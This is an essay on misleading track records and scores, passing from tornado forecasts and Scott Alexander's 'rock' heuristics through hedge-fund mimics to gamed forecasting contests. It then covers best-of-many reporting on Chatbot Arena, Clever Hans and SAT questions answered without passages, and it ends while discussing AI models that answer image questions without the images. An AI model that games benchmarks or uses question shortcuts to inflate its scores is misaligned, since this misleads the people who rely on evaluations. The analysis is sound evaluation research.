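Two later critics questioned the baseline of 1.82 lucky hits. George Curtis, who had worked for the Signal Service, pointed out in 1887 that tornadoes are much more common in some districts than in others, so a guesser who knew only that would get more hits. Halbert suspects that forecasts based only on past tornado records would have done about as well as Finley's, but hasn't done the calculation. A rough check suggests that knowing the geography would not have been enough. To get 28 hits from 100 forecasts by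 picking the right district, a guesser would need a district with tornadoes in 28% of its roughly 156 forecast periods. That district would have to account for about 44 of the 51 cases, but in the records studied by another critic, Henry Allen Hazen, ten districts had 30 or more storms each.

In *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, Hazen called Gilbert's method too harsh. If Finley forecast a tornado for one district and it touched down five miles over the boundary, the method counted both a false alarm and a miss. Hazen gave partial credit for near misses, which raised Finley's result for June 1885 from 15% to 49%. His complaint is fair, but partial credit would also have raised a guesser's score, and Hazen didn't work out by how much.

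### Experts a rock could replace

Finley's critics could settle the argument because 51 tornado cases turned up in three months. Many experts watch for something much rarer. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) imagines a security guard at a pillow shop who used to check for robbers when he heard a noise. It was always the wind, so he stops checking. He is then right 99.9% of the time but no longer useful, and Alexander remarks that a rock with "There are no robbers" written on it could do his job. Alexander also imagines a doctor who finds that nearly all her patients get better by themselves, so she stops examining them and tells everyone to take two aspirin. Most of her patients remember her as reassuring, but she misses two or three cancers over her career.

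Alexander's other examples include a commentator who dismisses every new technology, a sceptic who ridicules every odd-sounding claim, and an interviewer who always picks the candidate with the best college and the longest experience. Each follows a rule of thumb that is usually right. But their employers or readers are paying for someone who can spot the exceptions, and can't tell from the person's record that he isn't looking for them.

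On Alexander's volcanic island, the chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000 each year. Some of the queen's vulcanologists try to read the signs and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly follow a rock inscribed "The volcano is not erupting". The queen punishes the false alarms and promotes the people who are always right, until only followers of the rock are left to advise her when the volcano erupts. At those odds, someone who never gives a warning has a 97% chance of getting through a thirty-year career without a mistake. Skill scores are no help before the first eruption. Peirce's formula needs the share of eruptions that the forecaster predicted, and with no eruptions there is nothing to take a share of. (Investment records can hide rare losses in much the same way.)

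Consulting more experts can make a listener overconfident if the experts always give the usual answer. Suppose a rule of thumb puts the chance of safety at 99.9%. Several experts then say they have investigated and found it safe, and the listener becomes 99.999% sure. The listener's odds have risen about a hundredfold, from 999 to 1 to 99,999 to 1. Two independent experts could justify that increase if each was ten times as likely to give the all-clear in a safe case as in a dangerous one. But an expert who always gives the all-clear is equally likely to give it in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 999 to 1 no matter how many such experts the listener consults.

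### In defence of the rock

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that many of these people are doing their jobs well. A guard at a pillow shop is mainly there to be seen. He deters thieves and satisfies the insurance company, and a rock can't do either. Unlike a rock, he would also still react if he heard someone smashing things up.

Mowshowitz's best argument is that being alert has drawbacks. He estimates that Alexander's doctor sees 160,000 patients in her career. If she misses three cancers and one was untreatable anyway, catching the other two would mean examining 80,000 people for each life saved, with all the resulting worry, false positives and unnecessary treatment. In another of Alexander's stories, a port hires a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes, and the town prospers until one sinks its ships. Mowshowitz suggests that the other weathermen may not have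 been able to predict hurricanes either. If there was only a 2% chance of one after they gave a warning, cancelling voyages each time could easily have cost more than the hurricane did. When nobody can predict the exceptions, following the base rate is the best policy, and an expert who admits this is more useful than one who keeps giving warnings.

He also doubts that the rules of thumb are as reliable as Alexander supposes. The sceptic wrongly ridiculed one Covid treatment, so she would need to write roughly a thousand columns with no other mistakes to be right 99.9% of the time. He thinks false confidence is mostly the listener's fault, since anyone who knows that a rule is nearly always right should expect experts to use it. This argument holds for famous rules, but listeners often don't know which rule the experts are following.

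Mowshowitz's argument about the doctor is incomplete because it compares only examining nobody with examining everybody. A competent doctor examines only the few patients whose symptoms are worrying. The complaint about Alexander's doctor is that she has stopped doing this. Whether it is worth doing depends on how well she can pick out those patients and on how bad a mistake would be.

Mowshowitz thinks the queen's own incentives produced this result, because advisers will stop giving warnings if warnings only bring punishment, however good their information is. He suggests that she work out how often an honest adviser ought to raise the alarm, and get suspicious when too many years go by without a warning. She could also have someone secretly leave strange-smelling material near the volcano and see who reports it, which would expose followers of the rock without having to wait for an eruption.

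### When a warning is worth having

In the 1880s, Peirce gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, and in 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that the value of a forecast is how much better people fare with it than they would have without it. Finley's results can illustrate this.

Suppose precautions cost 1 unit each time and prevent a loss of L units if a tornado comes. Someone who acts on Finley's forecasts takes precautions 100 times and suffers 23 losses, at a total cost of 100 + 23L. Someone who follows the rock never takes precautions and suffers all 51 losses, at a total cost of 51L. Taking precautions every time costs 2,803.

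| Policy | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act (the rock) | 102 | 510 | 5,100 | 10,200 |
| Act on Finley's forecasts | 146 | 330 | 2,400 | 4,700 |
| Always act | 2,803 | 2,803 | 2,803 | 2,803 |

The rock is cheapest when precautions prevent little loss. Following Finley's forecasts becomes cheaper than following the rock once L is above 100 ÷ 28, or about 3.6, even though 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms. Above about 118, the 23 tornadoes he missed cost so much that taking precautions all the time is cheaper. The rock would rank first in every column by percentage correct, because that measure gives a missed tornado and a false alarm the same weight.

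A forecaster beats the rock when the share of warnings that come true, multiplied by the loss prevented, is greater than the cost of acting. In Mowshowitz's port, where 2% of warnings come true, cancelling voyages makes sense only if it prevents a loss more than 50 times the cost of cancelling. If 20% came true, the loss would only have to be more than 5 times the cost. Mowshowitz and Alexander could agree on every fact about the weathermen and still disagree about whether to listen to them, because they may have different losses in mind.

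With the table, we can also detect a forecaster who only seems to be trying. Someone who gave 100 warnings at random would catch 1.82 tornadoes on average, at a total cost of 100 + 49.18L. Whatever the value of L, either never acting or always acting is at least as cheap as following this person. Finley's forecasts are cheaper than both when L is between 3.6 and 118. Forecasts help most when L is about 55, where the two constant policies cost the same. At that value, Finley's would have saved 52.3% of what perfect forecasts would save, which is his Peirce score. Peirce's score penalizes false alarms lightly, so it suits people for whom a missed tornado is dozens of times worse than a wasted precaution. Gilbert's measure, which counts misses and false alarms equally, suits them less well.

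All this assumes that people receive the warnings and can act on them. Stephenson stresses that Finley's skill doesn't prove his forecasts were valuable to anyone. The forecasts were experimental, and three years later Curtis was still arguing that better-designed forecasts would justify telling the public.

A former lifeguard who commented on Mowshowitz's reply writes that lifeguards check the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and estimates that somebody was drowning on about one check in 100,000. A rock with "Nobody is drowning" written on it would therefore be right 99.999% of the time, but the commenter thinks at least one child would have died. Looking at a pool takes almost no effort, so it's worth doing even at those odds.

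Yes-or-no forecasts impose the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms on everyone. A family with a storm cellar might want to know about a 5% chance of a tornado, while a railway might not stop its trains for less than 50%. For this reason, Nichols recommended in 1890 that forecasters say how likely an event is, so that each user can decide when to act. However, a forecaster who always repeats the base rate still scores well under some ways of checking probabilities.

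## Track records made by risk-taking and luck

The followers of the rock on Alexander's volcanic island kept clean records because eruptions are rare. In finance, a person can build that kind of record on purpose and choose how impressive it looks. A gamble at fair odds changes the spread of results but not their average. It can turn an ordinary record into a long run of gains with a small chance of ruin, or make very good and very bad results more common. Either change helps someone whose judges see only some of the results, such as the funds that haven't collapsed yet or the contestant who finished first.

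### Selling insurance against a crash

In 2001 the economist Andrew Lo described an imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, $100 million invested in it in 1992 would have grown to $2.7 billion by 1999, with a gain every year. The same money in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have grown to $367 million. The fund sold put options, which pay the buyer if a price falls below a set level. Selling them is like selling insurance against a crash, because the seller collects a premium and usually pays nothing out. Lo's options paid out if the S&P 500 fell by more than about 7% within one to three months, and he tested the strategy on prices from a decade in which shares did very well.

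Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, turned this idea into a theorem. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, and many of them show investors only their audited gains and losses, not their trades. Let x be a fund's excess factor for a year, meaning its growth divided by the growth of a safe asset such as government bonds. A fund with x = 1.10 finished 10% ahead. An unskilled manager is one whose excess factor can't average more than 1, whatever strategy they choose. Foster and Young prove that such a manager can still produce any series of excess factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, each at least 1, with a probability of at least

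1/x₁ × 1/x₂ × … × 1/x_T

The proof describes a trade that does it. Suppose the fund has $100 and the target is 1.10. The manager finds an option that pays $1 if a share index ends the day below some level, and picks the level so that the option costs 1 − 1/1.10, or 9.09 cents. Selling 110 of these brings in $10. The fund now has $110, exactly enough to pay every buyer. If the index stays above the level, the manager keeps the $110 and holds the safe asset for the rest of the year. If it falls below, the buyers take everything. At a fair price, the chance of that is about 9.09%, so the fund survives with a probability of 1/1.10. (Shares tend to earn more than safe assets, which makes the real chance of a payout slightly lower than the price implies. This is why the theorem says "at least".)

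The table repeats the trade every year and measures the fund's value relative to the safe asset.

| Years | Chance that the fund survives | Value of $100 if it does | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | $110 | $100 |
| 3 | 75.1% | $133 | $100 |
| 5 | 62.1% | $161 | $100 |
| 10 | 38.6% | $259 | $100 |

After five years, 62% of these mimics have beaten the safe asset by exactly 10% every year, yet the expected gain over the safe asset from investing with a mimic is zero. The mimic only needs to know what returns a skilled manager earns, not how the manager earns them.

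A manager whose skill reliably earns an extra 10% will also have a perfect five-year record. If one manager in ten is that good and all the others are mimics, a manager with a perfect five-year record has only a 15% chance of being skilled. A longer perfect record is stronger evidence, but the likelihood ratio after T years is only 1.10 to the power of T. It takes about 30 years to reach 18, the ratio for the exam in the first section before anyone knew a trick.

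Nobody knows how many managers are mimics. Foster and Young cite Agarwal and Naik, who found that many share-trading funds have returns resembling those from selling insurance against a fall in the S&P 500. That doesn't show that the managers do it knowingly. A manager may sincerely believe in a strategy that has only been lucky so far, and investors end up with much the same result.

### Why pay rules don't screen out mimics

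Hedge fund managers commonly charge "two and twenty", or 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any excess return. Foster and Young calculate the fees for a fund that starts with $100 million and appears to beat a 5% safe rate by 10% a year. Over ten years, a skilled manager would earn more than $80 million. A mimic without that skill can expect more than $40 million, even after allowing for the chance that the fund collapses. Investors have tried to discourage mimics by changing how they pay managers.

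Under a high-water mark, the manager earns a bonus only when the fund is worth more than ever before. This rule doesn't affect a mimic, whose fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses.

Investors can also delay the bonus until the end of the ten years. If the mimic's fund lasts that long, it has grown to $352 million and the bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young give this as the expected bonus, but the fund has only a 38.6% chance of surviving. The mimic can therefore still expect a bonus of about $16.7 million, plus the yearly management fees, from a strategy that costs almost nothing to run.

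Making managers put their own money in the fund doesn't help much either. The mimic's own money is in a fair gamble, so it neither gains nor loses on average, and the mimic still collects fees from the other investors. Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), the published version of the work, reaches the same conclusion about clawbacks, which let investors take back earlier bonuses after a loss. A clawback can at most reduce the manager's bonuses to zero, and an honest manager with no skill would have earned no bonuses anyway.

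Any penalty large enough to keep out the mimics also keeps out the skilled managers. Suppose the manager must lock up $1 million for five years at the safe rate, and loses it if the fund collapses. A mimic then has a 62.1% chance of collecting the fees and a 37.9% chance of losing the million, so the fund is worth running only if the fees are above 0.379 ÷ 0.621 = $0.61 million. A skilled manager also needs fees above $0.61 million, because investing the million privately would earn that much more than the safe rate.

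This assumes that mimics care only about their average earnings. Someone who hates risk, or wants a long career, might not accept a 38% chance of ruin. Foster and Young reply that a mimic can reduce the risk by opening several funds under apparently separate management, each making independent bets.

Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on returns alone. Investors can learn more by seeing the fund's positions. If they know that a fund with $110 has sold 110 options, they can work out what a crash would do to it before one happens. However, Lo showed that a manager can disguise the strategy by replacing the options with a series of ordinary trades that produces the same gains and losses. The holdings on any one day might then look harmless, so investors also need to know the strategy and its risks. Skilled managers may not want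 to reveal their methods to rivals, but if they keep them secret, investors who can't tell them from mimics may stop investing with either.

### The squared-error score

A forecaster who wants to win a contest has reason to take risks. Second place usually earns nothing, so a higher chance of a terrible result matters little if it comes with a higher chance of an exceptional one.

Most forecasting contests ask for probabilities and score them by squared error. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of q, the score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower is better. When the true probability is p, the expected score is

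p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance in the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero only when q equals p. Someone who wants the best expected score should therefore say what they believe. For an event with a 70% chance, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and saying 0.9 gives 0.25. Comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions, because rare events give nearly everyone a low score, including someone who just repeats the base rate. (Many tournaments use the Brier score, which in its original form is the squared error doubled.)

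### The tournament paradox

The statistician David Aldous (2019) showed by simulation, in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, that the winner of a large forecasting tournament is not always likely to be one of the most accurate entrants, even though the most accurate forecaster has the best expected score.

Aldous's tournaments had 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant had a typical error, so someone with an error of 0.1 would say 0.45 or 0.65 at random when the true probability was 0.55. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant with an error of 0.1 beat one with an error of 0.2 about 92% of the time. But when Aldous entered 300 contestants, with errors ranging evenly from 0 to 0.3, the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

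He explains this with a simpler tournament in which all 100 true probabilities are 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and scores exactly 25.0, whatever happens. Another contestant says 0.4 or 0.6 at random, scoring 0.16 on each event where the guess leans the right way and 0.36 where it doesn't, for an average total of 26. Aldous puts the standard deviation at 0.98 (the exact figure is 1), so this contestant has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With twenty such rivals, the perfect forecaster has about a 95% chance of losing to at least one of them.

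Small errors do little harm on average under this scoring rule. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score on each question, but it moves the actual score by about 0.1 in one direction or the other. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score, as if they were one contestant. The moderately good ones give many different sets of answers, and in a large field some of those sets happen to lean towards what occurred, so their errors improve their scores.

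The full paradox appears only when some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous gave even the best entrant an error of 0.1 or 0.15, the more accurate contestants became more likely to win, though winners still came from further down the field than most people would guess. He also notes that his contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their answers wouldn't scatter as evenly around the truth. The model shows that the wrong contestant can win even when everybody is honest, but not how often this happens in real contests.

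There is also evidence that real tournaments identify skilled forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, which was funded by a US intelligence research agency, put the top 2% of its forecasters each year into elite teams of "superforecasters". Aldous quotes a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If their first-year scores had been mostly luck, their later scores should have fallen back towards the average. Working in elite teams may have improved their accuracy, so their later results aren't a clean measure of the skill they started with. Still, the project selected a whole group and then tracked its accuracy on new questions, which gives much better evidence of skill than a single first place.

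### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Aldous's contestants won by luck without trying to. A contestant who understands the scoring can add the extra variance deliberately.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and one prize. A forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival will report 0.9. If she honestly reports 0.8, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected squared error also rises, from 0.16 to about 0.18, but the prize doesn't depend on expected error.

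Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, runs an annual competition to predict American college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Modelling the games takes the skill the contest was meant to test, but the rest of his method would have been useless to anyone who only wanted to know who would win the games.

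*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen 2021) lists other tactics for raising scores on forecasting websites. If a site ranks people by average squared error, a forecaster whose average is 0.09 does better to skip any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, because she should expect answering it to worsen her average even if she knows the probability exactly. On sites that reward people for answering many questions, copying the crowd works well. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that someone who thoughtlessly entered the median forecast on every question on the website Metaculus could reach the top 100 within a few months. The copied forecasts would be good, but they would add no information to the crowd's.

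Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner. There are only finitely many ways that such a contest can turn out, but infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so some dishonest answer must do at least as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

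1/n + 1/n × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score here is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% now thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she says 0.95. Exaggerating no longer pays.

The drawback is that this lottery awards the prize almost at random. In a field of n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 300 entrants even a perfect forecaster would win less than 1% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most of them. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But the number of questions needed grows much faster with the size of the field than in an ordinary contest between honest forecasters, according to results cited by Srinivasan,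 Lin and colleagues (2025) in *WOMAC*. They know of no important competition that has used such a lottery, and think organisers dislike choosing winners partly by chance.

WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", is a scoring method meant to reduce the effect of luck. An outcome can only be 1 or 0, so it's a very rough guide to whether 0.6 was a good forecast. To score each contestant, the organiser finds the other contestants whose forecasts best matched the outcomes, averages their answers to each question, and measures the contestant's distance from that average. In Aldous's tournament, where every event has an even chance, the average of many people saying 0.4 or 0.6 would be close to 0.5. The perfect forecaster would then score close to 0 and the others close to 1.

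Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on data from two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They scored everyone on a random selection of questions and checked how well the scores predicted squared error on ten other questions. In both tournaments, the new scores predicted it better than ordinary squared error did. But old data can't show whether people would be more honest under the new rule, and the researchers' proof that honesty is stable covers only an ideal contest that scores people against the true probabilities.

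The design also depends on the best contestants being right on average. If they all share a mistake, as Aldous expects of people who read the same news, the rule penalises anyone who avoids it. For example, if the top forecasters give an event a 20% chance, one contestant says 90%, and the event happens, her squared error is 0.01 but her score under the new rule is 0.49.

### Reporting the best of many tries

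Someone who can enter a contest repeatedly doesn't need to exaggerate. They can keep making honest entries and publish only the best score.

Suppose that N candidates have the same true ability μ, and that each one's score varies around it by chance. If the variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

μ + c × σ

where c depends only on N. The table gives c and the resulting boost for a test on which chance typically moves a score by 5 or 11 points.

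| Candidates tested | c | Boost if σ = 5 | Boost if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The first few tries matter most. Going from one candidate to ten gives a larger boost than going from ten to fifty.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that AI companies could test unreleased models under false names on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of chatbots, see the scores privately and publish only the one they liked. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. They counted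 10 from Google in the same period and none from academic laboratories.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking. To see how much repeated entries could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine others in between.

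LMArena, the company that ran the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way and the two copies were only 17 points apart. But ordinary noise produces the boost in the table. If the margins are the usual 95% ranges, σ is about 11, and a company that tested 27 identical copies and published the best score could expect it to be 22 points too high.

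The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, so neither number is evidence about the real ranking. Its own analysis puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That fits the column for σ = 5, and more votes do make σ smaller. The simulated numbers are poor evidence of the boost's size, but LMArena's own estimate confirms that the boost exists.

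LMArena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. This is partly right, because the variants usually differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of s, and noise has a standard deviation of σ, then on average a fraction s² ÷ (s² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the other variants is real. When s and σ are equal, half the lead is luck. Even the real part of the lead shows only that the model is better at winning votes on this site. Meta's ranked entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer.

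New votes shrink the part of a score that came from luck. If a model enters the ranking with 3,000 votes and then collects another 3,000, the boost falls by half, and a score based only on the new votes would have no boost. LMArena promised that when a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The site is now called Arena, and under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several variants and see the results privately. Arena marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release.

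Singh and colleagues also thought that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing, but LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. The disagreement matters for fairness because if every company tested 27 variants, all would get a similar boost and the ranking would change much less.

### How much of a lead is luck

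Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden tries it would take before luck might explain a published lead. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so each extra version adds less chance of a lucky high score than an independent model would. In the cases they consider, 27 related variants call for the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

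They then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on fixed sets of questions. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tested hidden variants. Hidden testing could matter only for the other three pairs. For example, the third-placed model's lead stops being convincing if its makers tried three or more variants.

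A ranking can overstate its leader's score even when every company enters once and publishes everything, because first place tends to go to a model that was both good and lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured this on 14 AI benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, reranked the models on each one, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that first-place scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

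One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the researchers estimated their true level at about 78.3%. That difference of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record in 2025. Of the 173 models in the ranking, 13 were close enough to the top that the test couldn't reliably separate them.

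Xu and colleagues tested their correction by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's first score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. Benchmark designers can also reduce the inflation by adding tasks, but it shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving the 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500.

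## Exam questions answered from clues in the question

Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't help if test-takers can get the answers from clues in the wording of the question, the answer options or the behaviour of the person asking. In the best-known case, a horse called Clever Hans got the answers from the behaviour of the people questioning him.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, had a horse called Hans that seemed to read, spell, do sums and know the calendar. Hans answered mostly by tapping a forefoot. The psychologist Carl Stumpf helped to investigate and correctly reported that von Osten used none of the traditional tricks of animal trainers. Von Osten sincerely believed in the horse's abilities.

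In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes finding the explanation by varying what the questioner knew. To test reading, he showed Hans numerals on cards turned so that no person could see them, and compared the results with trials in which the questioner knew the numeral. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so neither man knew the sum. They then repeated the test with both numbers known.

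| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Counting balls | 100% of 8 | 0% of 8 |

Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he didn't, so that tiredness couldn't explain the horse's failures. In a spelling test, Hans had to tap out each letter's place in a table, and Pfungst had learned the places of only two letters, "a" and "s". Hans got those two right and all the others wrong. He did get four of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answer, but his keeper, who knew those four answers, was standing nearby.

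Hans needed to see the questioner to answer correctly. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and ran 102 trials. Hans was right in only two of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, but in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in those trials too, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures.

Pfungst spotted the signal while watching von Osten. After setting a problem, the questioner unconsciously leaned forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Spectators who didn't know about these movements never noticed Pfungst making them, however closely they watched. Hans was just as accurate when Pfungst thought of a number without asking a question.

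### Reading questions without the passage

Questions in a written exam can contain clues to their answers. Suppose an exam sets several questions on a passage about a canal. One asks why the canal company went bankrupt, so a candidate who hasn't read the passage can rule out an option in the next question that calls the canal a triumph. The candidate can also rule out options too extreme for any sensible author to have meant. Testing specialists consider skill at using such clues part of "test-wiseness", a general ability to take tests.

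In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) measured how much such clues helped students on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. In two experiments with 197 college students, they removed the passages from the exam's reading questions. Students without the passages still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing on questions with five options. Those who did well tended to have high scores on the ordinary verbal SAT, and the same questions tended to be hard with or without the passages. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading questions measured, to a substantial extent, something other than understanding the passages.

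*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* describes a similar experiment with two versions of the exam after its 1994 revision. Students again did much better than chance without the passages, and their scores again correlated strongly with their verbal scores. The researchers judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed.

Freedle and Kostin (1994), who worked at the Educational Testing Service, which wrote the exam, defended it in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* They studied what made questions difficult for students who had the passages, rather than removing the passages. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the reply from Katz's group, Freedle and Kostin considered 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions. The passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty, and the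 question features for little. If harder passages make for harder questions, students must be using the passages. Freedle and Kostin accepted that many questions could be answered without reading, but thought it unlikely that students did this in a real exam.

Sorrells and Britton (1997), in *An Improved Measure of Reading Skill*, summarise the other side's case. When the passage is missing, a well-written wrong option should attract at least as many students as the right one. On more than 60% of the questions that Katz and Lautenschlager used, students preferred the right one. The options themselves contained clues, mainly because some were more plausible than others.

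Both findings can be true, because a question about a difficult passage can have an answer that is obvious without it. Freedle and Kostin's analysis is evidence that students use the passages when they have them, and the experiments show how well students can do without them. The defence is therefore stronger as an account of how students normally behave than as an answer to the charge that the questions contain clues.

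Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students in eight secondary schools questions written for the revised exam, without the passages. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that there were 350 students. Powers and Wilson compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had answered the questions with the passages in earlier trials. The students without the passages did better than chance but worse than those who had them, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. If the larger group was less able on average, the comparison understates how much the passages helped.

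In a questionnaire afterwards, the students most often reported choosing answers that fitted the other questions, and working out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and options. These methods also led to right answers more often than the others they described. Half of the students thought that skipping the passage might help someone short of time, but most recommended reading it.

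### Whether inference from the questions is a verbal skill

A student who reconstructs a missing passage from five questions about it is doing more than guessing. Powers (1995) reanalysed the same students' results in *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, whose title describes answering without the passage as a verbal reasoning task. On this view, the correlation that worried Katz is reassuring, because students with high verbal scores do well without the passages by reasoning well about language.

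In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), Freedle and Kostin found that students without the passage answered a larger share of questions correctly when there were more questions about it, because each question supplied more context. As the number of questions rose, their results also more closely resembled those of students who had the passage. Freedle and Kostin suggest that students look for a coherent theme with or without the passage, and that only the material they work from differs.

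Even if this inference is a skill, it may not be the one the test is meant to measure. Finding a theme in scattered clues is surely part of reading, but a university also wants to know whether an applicant can follow an argument over several paragraphs and notice where it departs from the obvious. Someone who assumes the most likely theme will do badly on a passage with an unlikely one. The method also works only when there are several questions about the same passage.

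The digital SAT removed that condition by asking only one question about each short passage. The College Board, which owns the exam, checked whether students who took it on paper and then digitally kept their relative positions. Among nearly 100,000 students who retook it in the same format, the correlation between the two scores was 0.89, and the correlation between paper and digital scores was similarly high. If skill at combining clues across questions had produced many of the high paper scores, the second correlation should have been noticeably lower. This supports Freedle and Kostin's view that the clues mostly helped students who were good readers anyway. But correlation only reflects how students compare with one another, so it would not change if the clues had helped everyone equally. A single question can also still have an implausible set of options.

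Sorrells and Britton made a more direct comparison. They had 347 US Air Force recruits read 16 passages, half of them from the SAT, and take the usual multiple-choice test and a new test of how they connected the main ideas. The new test compared each recruit's answers with those of two experts who had read the same passage. Freedle and Kostin had said that evidence that high scorers form a coherent picture of the text would be more conclusive than their own. The two tests measured very similar things, although the new one better predicted final grades in technical training. This gives some support to multiple-choice reading tests. However, people who already know a subject can often say how its main ideas are connected without reading anything, so both tests may partly measure prior knowledge.

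### Image questions without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran the same kind of experiment on AI models that process images as well as text. They tested four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, with and without the visual material. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They kept the most on medical benchmarks.

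A percentage of accuracy kept is easy to misread, because it includes points that anyone would get by chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Someone who scores 75% with the scans and tosses a coin without them will keep two thirds of the original accuracy. A better measure subtracts chance from both scores, as the skill scores for tornado forecasts do:

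share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

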